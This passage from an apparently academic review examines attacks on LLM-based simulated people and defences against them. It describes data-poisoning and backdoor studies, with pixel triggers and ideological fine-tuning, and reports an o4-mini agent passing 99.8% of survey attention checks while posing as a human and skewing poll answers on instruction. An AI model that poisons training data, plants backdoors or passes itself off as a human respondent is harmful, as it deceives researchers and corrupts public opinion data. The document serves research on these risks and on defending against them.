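The attacks described so far leave the model's parameters unchanged. An attacker can also tamper with the data a model learns from, before anyone gives it a persona. Some of that data comes from surveys and experiments on people. A language model can now complete an online survey while posing as a person, so false answers can enter the data as it is collected.

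The human baseline for data poisoning is usually zero. If someone slips false records into a simulated patient's training data, the real patient has read nothing new and has no reason to change her mind, so any resulting shift in the simulated patient is excess response. A leaflet might persuade the real patient too, so part of the simulated patient's shift after reading one may be correct.

### How a few records can change a model

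In the two-level problem set out earlier, the attacker looked for the most effective poison within a fixed budget. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, turn this around and ask how few records the attacker needs to add to get a given result:

$$\min_{D}\ |D| \quad\text{such that}\quad \big\|\pi^{\dagger}-\pi^{L}\big\|_1\le\epsilon,\qquad\text{where}\quad \pi^{L}=L(\bar D\cup D,\ \mu)$$

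Here $\bar D$ is the clean data, $D$ the added records, $\mu$ the model before this round of training and $L$ the training procedure. The attacker wants the behaviour after training, $\pi^{L}$, to be within a distance $\epsilon$ of the target behaviour $\pi^{\dagger}$. For a simulated customer, the behaviour would be the probability of each answer to each question.

The effect of the added records is easy to work out if the "model" is just an average. If a share $f$ of the answers is false, and every false answer has the value $a$, a true mean of $m$ becomes

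$$(1-f)\,m+f\,a$$

Suppose a town's average support for a new bus route is 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attacker adds false answers of 1 that make up 2% of the total. The mean rises to 0.98 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51. Choosing different false answers can't raise it further, because 1 is the top of the scale. To reach 0.70, the attacker would have to supply 40% of all the answers.

A trained model can move much further, because its records don't all have the same influence on a given answer. A language model might learn from 50,000 records of which only a few hundred have anything to do with buses. If a share $q$ of the clean records bears on the question, the false share of the relevant records is

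$$\frac{f}{f+(1-f)\,q}$$

With $f$ at 2% and $q$ at 1%, this comes to 67%, and an average over the relevant records would rise from 0.50 to 0.84. Real training is more complicated, since records on one subject also affect answers on others. Still, the calculation shows why the false share of a whole dataset does not reliably indicate the damage.

An attacker can also achieve much of their aim by removing genuine records. In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) give every record a weight, where 0 deletes it, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 duplicates it. Their method calculates how much each weight affects the attacker's target estimate, adjusts the weights slightly, and recalculates as the estimate changes.

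They tried this on 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. In the full data, frequent flooding was associated with more zinc in the soil, with an estimated effect of 0.42 and a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. Deleting 20 well-chosen samples cut the estimate to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30, so a regulator would have gone from clear evidence to almost none. Deleting the 20 samples that individually gave the most support to a flooding effect changed the estimate much less.

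This attacker knew all the data and the statistical model, and the soil samples have nothing to do with behaviour. But survey teams routinely discard respondents who seem careless, and whoever writes the exclusion rule has some of the attacker's power. Each exclusion could look reasonable on its own, like the settings Cummins varied.

### Political views that spread between topics

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, measured how far a small set of partisan examples can shift a language model's ideology. (This is not the Chen team that built the lookup table or the one that studied ChangeMyView.) Starting from Pew survey questions, they had GPT-4 write about 1,000 questions on each of six topics, such as immigration, race and science, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question.

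The team then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on one side's answers about one topic, after removing questions that also touched on the other topics. GPT-4 labelled the fine-tuned models' own answers as left, neutral or right, which gives a score from −1 to 1:

$$S=\text{share of right-leaning answers}-\text{share of left-leaning answers}$$

A model whose answers are 70% left, 20% neutral and 10% right scores −0.6.

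The models' answers also shifted on topics that were not in their new training data. After being fine-tuned on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 gave strongly right-leaning answers about science. Some of its shifts on the economy came close to 2 points, the largest possible. GPT-3.5 shifted more than Llama-2-7B, and the team's other tests also suggest that larger models are easier to shift.

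Far fewer examples were often enough to shift a model's scores. After 100 left-leaning examples about gender and sexuality, Llama-2-7B's scores on race and the economy approached −1, and its score on immigration fell from roughly neutral to about −0.7. After 100 right-leaning examples, its scores on race and the economy moved well to the right, but its score on immigration barely changed.

Chen and colleagues also mixed 1,000 partisan examples with 52,000 from Alpaca, a public dataset of general instructions. The partisan examples made up only about 2% of the mixture but still shifted the scores substantially. This fits the calculation about relevant records, because the team chose Alpaca as neutral material, so most of the political examples in the mixture were probably partisan ones. (Alpaca itself moved the model somewhat to the left, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on Alpaca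 alone.)

GPT-4 both wrote the partisan answers and graded the results, so it might have been detecting its own style. To check this, the team gave the fine-tuned models the political compass test, which has 62 questions written by people and its own scoring method. The models shifted in the expected directions. Another problem is that the team's prompt for eliciting answers asked for a response that reflects "a distinct political ideology". A model given that instruction may well shift further than one answering an ordinary survey question.

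None of these models had a persona, so we don't know whether a simulated conservative would have kept her views after left-leaning training. She might not have, because the Columbia twins' answers were closer to the model's generic answers than to those of the people they represented. If poisoning changes the generic answers, the twins' answers will probably change too.

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) provide a little more evidence on this in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Phi-2, Mistral and Llama-3 to represent five positions, from "Progressive-Left" to "Conservative-Right". Some of the training data came from statements by American politicians, whom the team placed on the spectrum based on which bills they had co-sponsored. Each model first learned a broad left or right position and then a narrower one. Fine-tuning made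 the models much better at representing the five positions, while telling them which ideology to adopt helped only slightly.

If training influences a model so much more than an instruction does, a persona may do little to correct a poisoned model. However, Paschalides and colleagues studied whether instructions could add to the effect of training, not whether they could undo it.

They also fine-tuned the models openly and controlled all the data, whereas a poisoner has to get records into someone else's dataset. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model this step. All five models in these two studies are old, so newer ones may react differently. Both studies also used fairly small datasets for fine-tuning. Pre-training uses a vast amount of text, of which 100 examples would be a tiny share, so we can learn little from these results about how many false documents an attacker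 would need at that stage.

### Models that learn from behaviour

Online tutoring systems use student-knowledge models, which use a student's past answers to predict whether the next one will be right. One widely used type is a recurrent network, like the fitted choice models in the laboratory games. In *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training data of a model of this type and two simpler ones by imitating students who try to get through the exercises without learning.

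The simulated attackers could change recorded answers, response times and requests for hints. One attack replaced correct answers with wrong ones that took one second, as if the student were guessing. Another added bursts of hint requests followed by quick correct answers. The third imitated a student trying one option after another until one was correct. Liu and colleagues used poisoning rates of 5%, 25% and 50%, then tested the models on unaltered records.

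They scored the models by AUC, which is the probability that a model predicts a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The random errors lowered AUC by 15.2% on average, which would lower a score of 0.75 to about 0.64. Hint abuse lowered it by 1.8% on the only dataset that included hints, and trying the options in order made almost no difference.

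Poisoned data could do harm without changing AUC, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If hint abuse made a model overestimate every student's chance of answering correctly by ten percentage points, the AUC would stay the same, but the tutoring system would move everyone on to harder work too early. Liu and colleagues leave the effect on estimates of students' knowledge to future work. Their attacks were designed only to imitate bad habits. A company that wanted its course to look effective would choose false records for that purpose, and a check of AUC might well miss them.

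Other attackers want a model to behave normally until they give it a signal. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, planted such a backdoor in models that learn to copy a demonstrator. The demonstrator drove a car in a racing game and could accelerate, brake, steer left, steer right or do nothing. The attacker could edit the images in the training data but not the recorded actions. The team put a red three-by-three-pixel square in the corner of some frames where the demonstrator accelerated. The recorded actions were all still genuine, so checking them would not turn up a false one.

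Marking 5% of the acceleration frames, or 2.31% of all the data, made the model accelerate about 96% of the time when the square appeared in later tests, compared with 31% for a model trained on clean data. Without the square, the poisoned model drove almost as well as the clean one, with an average score of 839 against 841.

The attacker could also do more damage by choosing when to show the square. Showing it 100 times at random moments lowered the average score from 833 to 795. When Kalra and colleagues instead showed it 100 times at moments when the model was almost certain that some other action was right, the average fell to −4,732, although the results varied widely between runs. A patch of random noise shown with the same timing lowered the score much less, from 858 to 577.

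The demonstrator was a trained program, but a similar attack might work on a model fitted to people's choices. Suppose the records of the two-square game include the screen's background colour, and an attacker changes the recorded colour to green on a few trials where people chose the left square. The network could learn to predict "left" whenever the screen is green, although no player's choice depended on the colour. The usual test on players left out of the training data would not reveal this if none of them saw a green screen.

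Language models also learn from behaviour when developers train them on people's preferences. A person reads two answers and says which is better, and training then favours the kind of answer people prefer. In the method that Nika and colleagues analyse first, each answer has a score, and the probability that someone prefers an answer with score $r_1$ to one with score $r_2$ is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

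Suppose 600 out of 1,000 people prefer a cautious answer about tablets to a confident one. The gap in scores that best fits these choices is $\log(600/400)$, or about 0.41 in favour of the cautious answer. An attacker can reverse the sign by adding 201 false preferences for the confident answer, the same number of false votes needed to overturn a 600 to 400 election result.

The attack becomes more efficient when the scores depend on features that many answers share, such as tone or length. The attacker can then write pairs of answers that differ mainly in the feature he wants to reward, and each false preference affects the score of every answer with that feature. Nika and colleagues derive limits on how many pairs he would need, assuming that he can write pairs with any difference he likes and fully knows the training setup. Their results also suggest that a newer method, which trains the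 model directly on the preferences without using scores, tends to keep it closer to the original model when the attacker's target is far from that original.

### Automated respondents in human surveys

An attacker who can't reach a developer's dataset may still be able to reach a survey that feeds into it. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that answers online surveys as if it were a member of the public. It runs on OpenAI's o4-mini language model, with randomly drawn demographics and a record of its earlier answers. It closely resembles the simulated people pollsters use, except that the pollster would believe it was real.

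Survey companies use attention checks, such as a question that tells people to pick a particular option, to catch careless respondents and simple bots. Westwood gave the program 20 of these checks with each of 300 personas, and it passed 99.8% of the 6,000 trials. This result shows that a language model can give the right answers, but not that it can take part in a real survey panel. To save time, Westwood collected the answers for these experiments directly from the model instead of entering each one on a survey site, although he also documents a complete run on a real survey platform.

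Adding one sentence to the prompt changed the program's answers. Without it, the program named China as America's main military rival 86.3% of the time. When instructed to avoid anything negative about China, it named China 11.7% of the time and Russia in nearly all other cases. An instruction to favour the Republican party raised the Republican share of the 2028 presidential vote from 38.3% to 97.3%, and an instruction to favour the Democrats lowered it to 1%. The personas' party affiliations hardly changed, so weighting the sample by party would not remove the bias.

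A few such respondents can reverse the lead in a close race, though a sample made up entirely of them would look absurd. Suppose 750 of 1,500 people support one candidate, 735 support the other, and 15 support neither. Sixteen added answers for the second candidate would put that candidate ahead, 751 to 750. The second candidate's share would rise only from 49.0% to 49.5%, about as small a change as the one in the bus survey's average. The change matters because newspapers report who is ahead.

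Westwood made the same calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents, and adding between 10 and 52 answers, depending on the poll, would have flipped the predicted outcome. Leads that small are within the margin of error, though, so a careful reader would have treated the race as a tie with or without the added answers.

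According to Westwood, creating a false lead outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 added answers. The 45 or so beyond those needed to create a false lead are about 2.8% of a typical sample, which suggests that he used the margin pollsters usually publish. That margin applies to one candidate's share, and the margin for the gap between two candidates is roughly twice as wide. In the invented poll, the false lead would exceed the published margin after 54 added answers, but it would take 93 to exceed the margin for the gap. Those 93 answers would still be only about 6% of the sample.

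Averaging several polls wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In one of Westwood's simulations of ten polls with 1,500 respondents each, an attacker added fewer than 30 answers to each of just five polls. That was enough to make a narrow lead in the average look like a statistical tie.

All of these are calculations of what an attacker could do, not records of an attack. The attacker would need accounts on survey panels, and the panels would have to select those accounts for the right polls. Westwood thinks surveys that anyone can join are the most exposed, and polls that recruit people by random telephone number or postal address are probably immune.

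Someone who runs automated respondents may only want the payment. Westwood estimates that the program can complete a typical survey for about five cents, while a standard survey might pay $1.50. Even without political instructions, its answers can push a study's result in a particular direction. Westwood repeated a well-known experiment on whether Americans are more willing to support a military strike if the target is not a democracy:

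| | Support for striking a non-democracy | Support for striking a democracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier replication | 50% | 41% | 9 points |
| Automated respondents | 57% | 23% | 34 points |

The excess response is about 25 points. The program correctly identified the purpose of the study in more than 84% of trials, and Westwood concludes that it adjusted its answers to fit that purpose. It may instead have been repeating the published result, as Peng and colleagues suspected of their twins. In a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the excess was only about 3 points.

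A few such respondents would do limited harm to a study like this, because it measures a difference between averages. If 5% of the sample were automated, the 9-point difference would become about 10 points. That change could still push a borderline result over the threshold for publication.

### How common automated respondents are

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, agree that language models pose challenges for surveys but object to the word "existential". They distinguish between a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that takes part in a panel over time without human involvement. In their view, Westwood demonstrated only the second. Well-run panels keep long-term records on their members and look for unusual patterns across surveys, so they might still detect an agent that passes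 one set of checks.

This objection is fair, because the program did not belong to any panel when it passed the 6,000 checks. The complaint that Westwood withholds his code is weaker. He says in his October 2025 draft that the code for generating and analysing the answers is public, and that he held back only the submission scripts, to prevent misuse. Other researchers can therefore repeat the checks, but they can't use his program to test the point in dispute, which is whether it would survive in a real panel.

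Some of the critics have a commercial connection to the question. The reply discloses that Gordon works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and that Rothschild used to advise it. The critics submitted the reply in February 2026 to *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's article. The journal rejected it in May, and the group then posted it online unchanged. The rejection is weak evidence about who is right, because journals reject replies for many reasons.

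Gordon also led an attempt to measure how common automated respondents are, with funding from Prolific. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a person probably hadn't written. Among 400 responses from a thirteenth source, Amazon Mechanical Turk, the figure was around 16%. (Dezfouli and colleagues recruited players for their choice games there, but that was several years before chatbots could do this.)

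Even the 16% may include few language models. The suspicious responses were inconsistent and showed poor understanding of the questions, whereas the chatbots Gordon's team tested did better than people on nearly all measures. Gordon thinks most of the suspicious responses came from the simple scripted bots that have troubled online surveys for decades.

The result depends on a detection tool made by Prolific. In a test, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and raised no false alarms on 124 completed by people. Those 124 correct results are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 2.4%, so the true rate of chatbot use could be zero when the measured rate is below 1%. The tool might also miss agents unlike the five in the test, and the study used participants with high approval ratings, who may be more reliable than others. Westwood, who declined an invitation to take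 part, told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the findings because Prolific has not given them access to the tool.

Much higher numbers also circulate, but they measure other things:

| What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Responses from 12 companies with text that a person probably didn't write | Under 1% |
| The same, for Mechanical Turk | About 16% |
| Respondents in a 2024 Prolific sample who said they had used AI on open-ended questions | 34.3% |
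| Raw survey responses that one data-quality company considers fraudulent, with or without AI | 31% |

Westwood cites the last two figures. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use of language models in writing-heavy crowd work at close to a third. Most of those users are presumably real people with their own opinions, but a chatbot may have shaped how they expressed them, or even what they decided to say. This may be a bigger problem than fully automated respondents for a researcher who wants to build a digital twin from written answers.

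A similar dispute concerns behavioural experiments, which supply the data for fitted choice models. Van der Stigchel and colleagues noticed unusual response-time patterns in one of their Prolific datasets and suggested that bots might be responsible. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* replied that unusual response times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the original team accepted that its markers could not show that bots were present, but maintained that such studies are vulnerable.

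There is good evidence that a language model can pass as a survey respondent, but so far only weak evidence that many do. That could change quickly. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

### From a contaminated survey to a simulated person

False survey answers could reach simulated people. For example, a developer might fine-tune a model on them, much as Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Centaur on experimental records, or a researcher might build personas from them. None of the studies described here traces contaminated survey data into a model trained on it. The claim that such data could change simulated people is therefore an inference from two separate findings, that automated respondents can enter surveys and that small amounts of false data can change a model.

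Contamination can also affect the test of a simulated person, even if its training data are clean. Suppose a share $c$ of the supposedly human sample is automated and reacts to a message just as the simulated people do. Then

$$\text{measured excess}=\Delta_{\text{model}}-\big[(1-c)\,\Delta_{\text{people}}+c\,\Delta_{\text{model}}\big]=(1-c)\,(\Delta_{\text{model}}-\Delta_{\text{people}})$$

In the earlier example, a leaflet moved simulated patients by 12 points and real ones by 4, an excess response of 8. If 16% of the "real" patients were language models, the researcher would measure an excess of only 6.7. The simulation would look more faithful than it is, because the researcher would partly be comparing language models with one another. At a contamination rate of 1%, the measured excess would be 7.9, so the error is negligible if the low estimates of contamination are right.

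A digital twin based on an automated respondent's answers should match that respondent unusually well, because language models produced both sets of answers. A researcher who kept only the participants whose twins seemed most accurate might therefore keep a disproportionate number of automated respondents.

A low overall share of false responses offers less protection when an attacker targets a small group. Suppose a survey of 2,000 people includes 12 beekeepers, and an attacker adds six false ones who all oppose a pesticide ban. The false respondents make up only 0.3% of the sample but a third of the beekeepers. The survey's overall totals would look normal, but a simulated beekeeper based on the data could badly misrepresent real beekeepers' views on the ban.

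Researchers could test the whole route from false survey answers to changed simulated beliefs without involving a real survey panel. They could add known false answers to a copy of an existing survey, fine-tune one model on the original and another on the altered copy, and ask simulated people based on each model the same questions. If they varied the number of false answers and how narrowly those answers targeted one group, they could measure how much contamination it takes to change a simulated person's stated beliefs.

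## Ways to make simulated people and the findings drawn from them more robust

Researchers can respond to these attacks by trying to build simulated people whose stated beliefs change as real people's would, or by accepting that simulated people will sometimes be wrong and using real people's answers to correct the final result. A pharmacy that wants to rehearse a conversation with a reluctant patient needs a realistic simulated person, but a corrected estimate is enough if it only wants to know what share of patients would take a tablet.

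### Keeping the belief outside the language model

In most simulations, a language model both decides how far a message changes an opinion and writes the reply. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, separate these jobs. Their software stores the simulated person's belief as a number. When someone speaks, a language model called the appraiser rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the words support one side over the other, and a fixed rule uses the rating to update the number. A second model call, the generator, gets a description of the new belief in words and writes what the person says. (The belief network in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* divides the work in a similar way.)

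Telling a language model to follow the rule on its own is less reliable. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* reports that large models roughly follow Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when evidence arrives, but depart from it in predictable ways even when the prompt tells them to follow it.

In the belief layer, each simulated person has a tally $\alpha$ of evidence for a claim and a tally $\beta$ of evidence against it. After a message with rating $e$,

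$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha_0+\gamma(\alpha-\alpha_0)+e,\qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta_0+\gamma(\beta-\beta_0)+(1-e),\qquad b=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ are the starting tallies and $b$ is the belief. The forgetting factor $\gamma$ is 0.7, so each message loses 30% of its remaining weight whenever a new one arrives. The starting tallies never fade. Their sum, $\kappa=\alpha_0+\beta_0$, sets how stubborn the person is.

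Suppose a patient is undecided about a tablet and has starting tallies of 2 and 2, so $\kappa$ is 4. A friend praises the tablet, and the appraiser rates the remark 0.9. The tallies become 2.9 and 2.1, and the belief rises from 0.50 to 0.58. If the friend makes equally favourable remarks for ever, the belief settles at

$$b^*=\lambda_0\,b_0+(1-\lambda_0)\,e,\qquad \lambda_0=\frac{\kappa(1-\gamma)}{\kappa(1-\gamma)+1}$$

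where $b_0$ is the starting belief.

| Stubbornness $\kappa$ | Belief after one remark | Belief after endless remarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

A persuader therefore can't completely override the patient's starting belief. Without forgetting ($\gamma=1$), all three patients would eventually reach 0.90, because new evidence would accumulate until the starting tallies no longer mattered. With forgetting, the long-run result matches the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, with $\lambda_0$ in place of the stubbornness $s$.

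### Tests of the belief layer

Akbar and colleagues had groups of 20 agents discuss whether a fictional town should expand its railway or keep its roads. They invented the town so that the models would have no strong opinion about it. They ran the discussions on four language models and then estimated each agent's stubbornness from how its belief had moved. The estimates were always in the right order but somewhat low. For example, a stubbornness of 32 was estimated at 25 to 30. In groups with stubborn camps at both extremes, the final beliefs were close to what the Friedkin–Johnsen rule predicts, with $R^2$ between 0.93 and 0.99.

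These results show that the layer works as designed, but not that people behave the same way, because the study includes no data on human opinion changes. The rule may be too simple in one respect. Under this rule, a committed minority gains influence smoothly as it grows, and Akbar and colleagues prove that there can never be a tipping point. Yet they cite experiments in which a minority won over a group once it reached a critical size.

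The appraiser can also distort what it rates. When all the agents were very pliable and their opinions averaged 0.50 at the start, the group should have settled near 0.50, even after many rounds. It did with GPT-5.4 (0.50) and roughly with GPT-5.4-mini (0.44), but it ended at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout, although nobody had attacked these groups. With Claude, a speaker whose belief was 0.35 came across to listeners as about 0.24, and small errors in the same direction added up over 20 rounds. The study measured the generator and the appraiser together, so the error may come from how the generator wrote the remarks or from how the appraiser rated them.

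The team had adjusted each appraiser using 100 remarks labelled by one person. This made the ratings less overconfident but could not remove a consistent bias. The team found the problem because the layer recorded every rating. With an ordinary simulation, they would have reported that the town overwhelmingly wanted to keep its roads.

An attacker would look for messages that the appraiser overrates. Akbar and colleagues did not test this, but their appraiser rates which side a remark supports, and every remark counts as new evidence. A persuader who only repeats "expand the railway" might therefore sway the agent, up to the limit set by its stubbornness. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar layer that partly addresses this problem. It scores the strength of each argument, and if two arguments for the same side are nearly identical, it counts only the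 stronger one. An attacker could still try paraphrasing an argument until the software treats it as new.

An appraiser may also misjudge what people find convincing. The models in Chen and colleagues' ChangeMyView study gave too little weight to emotional appeals, and an appraiser with the same fault would bias every belief it helps to update.

The layer should offer some protection against hostile conversation history, because old messages can change the stored belief only through the rule. It does not protect against someone who can edit the tallies. Changing them from 2 and 2 to 20 and 2 would raise the patient's belief to 0.91 without persuasion, although a log would record a change with no corresponding message.

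### Whether more stubborn means more human

Raising $\kappa$ makes every shift smaller, so it would be the wrong change for a model that already shifts too little, as GLM-4.7 did with the Reddit replies. A researcher therefore needs a human baseline before changing $\kappa$.

Yang and colleagues had such data for 2,495 people who gave their opinions before and after an online discussion. Opinions ran from −1 to 1. Their rule has one setting for how much new arguments count and another for how firmly people hold to their starting opinion. They applied the rule to each person's starting opinion and the messages that person received, then compared the result with the person's real final opinion.

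| Group | People | Average size of change | Error if we assume no change | Error with fitted settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not move | 1,379 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
| Moved with the arguments | 542 | 0.62 | 0.718 | 0.395 |
| Moved against the arguments | 400 | 0.63 | 0.737 | 0.662 |
| Everyone | 2,495 | 0.28 | 0.489 | 0.466 |

(The last row includes 174 people who are in none of the groups above.)

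A simulated person that never changed its views would have an overall error of 0.489, almost as low as the fitted rule's 0.466. But it would be useless for testing messages, because it would predict that none of them works. A good score on a sample in which most people kept their views is therefore weak evidence that a simulated person responds properly to arguments.

Shifts towards and away from the arguments also largely cancel out, leaving an average shift of about 0.03 towards them. Giving everyone the same stubbornness could reproduce that average by moving everyone very slightly, but these people behaved very differently. Yang and colleagues found that the three groups needed very different settings.

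They could sort people into groups only after seeing their final opinions, so the settings for each group can't be used to predict whose opinions will change. A researcher could copy the overall mix of stubborn and persuadable people, but the right mix probably depends on the situation. People who join a citizens' assembly expecting to listen and compromise may well be more open than people in a short online chat. The simulation also needs people's real starting opinions, because Pohl and colleagues found simulated belief changes unreliable without them.

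### Heuristic repair and statistical calibration

A belief layer is still an attempt to make the model more like people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach heuristic. Researchers adjust the prompt, temperature or training, show that the model matches people in some cases, and then trust it in cases nobody has checked. Hullman and colleagues consider this reasonable for exploring ideas and choosing what to study next, but not for confirming a claim about people.

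Hullman and colleagues' main objection is that a model can be accurate and still lead to the wrong conclusion. If a model overestimates Democrats' donations to a charity by $2 and underestimates Republicans' by $2, the average donation in an evenly split sample is right, but the gap between the parties is wrong by $4. They also cite a test in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet an estimate based on the labels was biased by about 30%, and the estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

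To rule this out, a researcher would have to show that the model's errors are unrelated to anything in the analysis. That requires knowing how people would have answered, and a researcher who knew that would have little reason to simulate them.

Statistical calibration leaves the model as it is and measures its error on real people. The researcher simulates a large number of people and also collects real answers from a smaller matched sample, whose members the model simulates too. The corrected estimate is

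$$\hat\theta=\underbrace{\bar f_{\text{large}}}_{\text{simulated, large run}}-\big(\underbrace{\bar f_{\text{matched}}}_{\text{simulated, matched sample}}-\underbrace{\bar y_{\text{matched}}}_{\text{real answers}}\big)$$

If the model gives 0.60 and people give 0.52 in the matched sample, the model is 0.08 too high. If the large run gives 0.62, the corrected estimate is 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54.

The method belongs to a family called prediction-powered inference. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, trace the logic to the difference estimator, which survey statisticians used long before language models. The same subtraction works for the effect of a message, as long as some people in the matched sample see the message and others don't, and the quantity in brackets is then the excess response. If a leaflet moves simulated patients by 12 points and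 real ones by 4 in the matched sample, the excess response is 8 points. If the leaflet moves simulated patients by 11 points in the large run, the corrected effect is 11 − 8 = 3 points.

### What an attack does to the correction

An attack can affect the large run, the simulated answers in the matched sample, or the human answers. If it adds $a_L$, $a_M$ and $h$ to these averages, the corrected estimate changes by

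$$a_L-a_M+h$$

| What the attack changes | Large run | Matched, simulated | Matched, human | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Adds 0.10 to all simulated answers | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Adds 0.10 to the large run only | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Adds 0.10 to the simulated matched sample only | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Replaces 5% of the human answers with 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.544 | 0.564 |

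The correction therefore removes even a very large distortion if it affects both simulated runs equally. Poisoned training data will often affect both equally, because both runs use the same model. A distortion in only one run remains in the result. For example, after a researcher simulates the matched sample but before the large run, an attacker might edit a web page that the simulated people consult. A backdoor could have the same effect if its trigger appeared only in the large run's profiles. Running both sets of personas together in random order, with the same prompt, sources and model version, would make such a difference between the runs less likely.

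Contaminated human answers also bias the estimate. If 5% of the supposedly human respondents are bots that always answer 1, the estimate and the average of the human answers both rise by 0.024. Simulating more people does not reduce this error.

An accurate overall estimate can also hide errors for particular groups. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) applied one overall correction to simulated reports of Americans' daily calorie intake. The error shrank in six of the seven groups they list, but for women it rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. An attack aimed at one group could leave the overall estimate right and that group's estimate badly wrong. Correcting each group separately would help, but each group would then need enough human participants.

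### Assumptions and the number of people needed

The correction assumes that the matched sample and the large run represent the same population. It also assumes that the developer did not train or tune the model on the human answers used for the correction, because the model's error on those answers would then look too small. Krsteski and colleagues tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and the correction. The error was lowest when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction.

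People who decline to answer can break the first assumption. Patients who distrust doctors, for example, may be less willing to complete a survey about doctors. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) studies a version of the correction that adjusts for who responds. The adjustment needs a list of everyone invited, and it works only if the known facts about people explain who answers. When people's decision to respond depended on what their answer would be, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so in at most 0.2% of simulated surveys. The adjustment can't be used with Twin-2K-500, the panel behind the Columbia twins, because the dataset has no record of people who were invited but did not respond.

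We might hope that a large simulated run would greatly reduce the number of people needed. How far it does depends on the variance of the corrected estimate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-\lambda f)}{n}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the large run and $n$ is the number of real people. $\lambda$ controls how much the simulated answers count. It is 1 in the examples so far, and setting it to 0 would ignore the model. When $N$ is very large, only the second term matters.

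Suppose the simulated answers vary as much as the human ones and correlate with them at 0.2, about the figure for the Columbia twins. With $\lambda=1$, the variance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6 times what the human answers alone would give, which has the same effect as discarding more than a third of the participants. The best $\lambda$ is 0.2, which lowers the variance to 0.96 of the original. A pollster who needed 1,000 people would still need about 960.

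Experiments have found similarly small savings. Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human answers to each of three survey questions. The simulated estimates were off by 35% to 86% on average before correction, depending on the method, and by 2.8% to 5.4% after correction with a tuned $\lambda$. On average, the tuned correction improved precision only as much as adding 1% to 7% more participants would have. With $\lambda=1$, precision fell as if they had lost 32% to 43% of their participants. Wei and Zhu tested 83 survey outcomes and found average gains of under 3% from language models, compared with 7% to 12% from conventional programs trained on human answers.

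Tuning also limits some attacks. With $\lambda=0.2$, the estimate in the example would be 0.52 + 0.2 × (0.62 − 0.60) = 0.524. An attack that added 0.10 to the large run alone would raise the estimate by 0.02 instead of 0.10. An attack on the human answers would still have its full effect.

Very small human samples can't support the tuning. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that for bell-shaped data the tuned correction beats the human average only if the correlation is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of people in the human sample. With a correlation of 0.2, this requires more than 27 people. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the size of the human sample, and cautions that counting simulated answers as real ones makes the required sample look smaller than it is.

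Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has recruited enough people to measure the model's error could do just as well using only those people's answers. Often the answer will be yes. The correction makes most sense when each participant is expensive and a small gain in precision matters, as in some health studies.

### Registering prompts, varying them and holding people back

Cummins advised researchers to register their settings in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. The plan should name the exact prompt and model version, the number of runs and the result that would count as failure. Tigre and Souto's checks apply only to a particular prompt setup, model version, population and time, so a model update would require a new check. In their scheme, failing a check set in advance can rule out a simulation, but passing is not enough to show that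 it is trustworthy.

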